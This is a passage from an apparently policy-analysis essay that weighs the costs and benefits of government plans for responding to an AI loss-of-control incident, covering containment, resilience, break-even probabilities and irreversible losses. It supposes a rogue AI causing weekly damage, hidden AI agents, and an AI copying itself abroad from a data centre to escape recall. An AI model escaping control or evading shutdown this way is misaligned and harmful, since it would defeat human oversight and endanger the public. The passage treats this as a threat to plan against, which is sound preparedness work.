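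Companies could also pay for part of the work. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that leading developers and cloud companies keep staff responsible for AI risk and formal routes for raising an alarm. Smaller firms could start with a list of the AI systems they use and a way for people to override the important ones. Insurers and large customers could reward firms that do this. But Jackson warns that a firm may hesitate to spend money on protection if damage can still spread to it from a less careful firm.

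### Resilience does not stop the source

The main reply to this argument is that resilience reduces the damage but may leave the AI system free to cause more. If a rogue AI did $100 billion of damage a week for 50 weeks, the total would be $5 trillion. Resilience that reduced the damage by 30% would cut the total to $3.5 trillion. Stopping the system after five weeks would cut it to $500 billion without extra resilience, or $350 billion with it.

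These invented figures favour containment because they are based on the assumption that someone can stop the system. If nobody can, only resilience helps. Resilience also gives responders more time and makes a long shutdown less harmful, so a containment plan would work better in a resilient country. Smith and colleagues reported that the players in RAND's exercise wanted both.

The disagreement narrows further because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which a dedicated plan would need. They admit that some other measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether to fund specialists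 and grant powers whose main use would be to stop an AI system.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like the one above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have neither a useful record nor an exact model, so forecasters offer personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. Their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, says more bluntly that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

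A break-even probability partly avoids the problem, because officials need to judge only whether the true figure is above or below it. But the break-even point for AI is very uncertain. It ranges from about 0.004% a year with the most favourable values of *s* and *q* in the earlier table to about 1% with the least favourable, and reasonable people could put the probability of a major loss of control anywhere in that range, or outside it. Wasil and colleagues point out that governments also prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics without knowing what form they will take or when they will come, but those hazards have all happened before.

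The effect of a dedicated AI plan would be hard to observe even after years of spending. A chapter on terrorism for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares the costs and benefits of policies, notes that it is hard to know how many attacks would have occurred without a given measure. Similarly, a decade without a loss-of-control incident would not show whether the AI plan had worked.

However, officials can measure some of the other factors without waiting for a disaster. A technical drill against hidden AI agents would help planners estimate *s*, and repeating the drill with other kinds of systems would help them estimate *q*. If the response team failed every time, the government could stop paying for the plan, no matter how likely it thought the event was.

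Planners can also cost each part of a plan separately, much as Davis compared purchases within a portfolio. Suppose a contact list, a reporting line and a yearly exercise cost $5 million and provide a fifth of the plan's benefit, about $50 billion. They would break even at a yearly probability of 0.01%, while the rest of the plan, which costs $45 million, would break even at about 0.023%. A sceptical official could consistently fund the first part and refuse the second.

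### Losses that nobody can reverse

A 0.1% chance of losing $5 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $5 billion. Most people would consider the first worse, since a country can easily absorb $5 billion. Zhuang and Bier showed that a defender who dislikes large losses may protect several targets even when none would be worth protecting by itself.

Economists often allow for this by assuming that each halving of income hurts equally. For a country that produces $30 trillion a year, losing $5 trillion in one year would then count about 1.1 times as much as it does in the simple model, and the plan's benefit would rise from $248 million to about $270 million. Losing half of the country's output would count 1.4 times as much, and losing 90% would count 2.6 times as much. The correction is small for a disaster from which the country recovers, but it grows without limit as the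 loss approaches the country's entire output.

The method breaks down here, as the rule for ordering a shutdown did. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the same reasoning supports policies that would undo each other. Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations with infinities on similar grounds. A response plan also does nothing once control is permanently lost, so its estimated benefit should include only stopping events that would otherwise have become permanent.

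Officials could report that credit separately instead of converting it into dollars. Suppose one in 20 major losses of control would become permanent, and the plan would prevent a tenth of those cases when it fitted the event. With the earlier values for *p* and *q*, the plan would reduce the yearly chance of a permanent loss of control by one in 400,000. Ministers could then decide whether that reduction was worth paying for on top of the $248 million, without having to agree on a price for human extinction.

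*Radical Optionality* proposes another way to account for irreversibility: building government capacity now to keep more choices open later. It bases this on a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years and deep uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. The same principle can guide the response to an incident. Engineers can reconnect a data centre after a day, but if they leave it connected, an AI system could copy itself abroad in that time and they may never be able to recall it. Officials could therefore isolate a data centre on weaker evidence than they would need for a national power cut.
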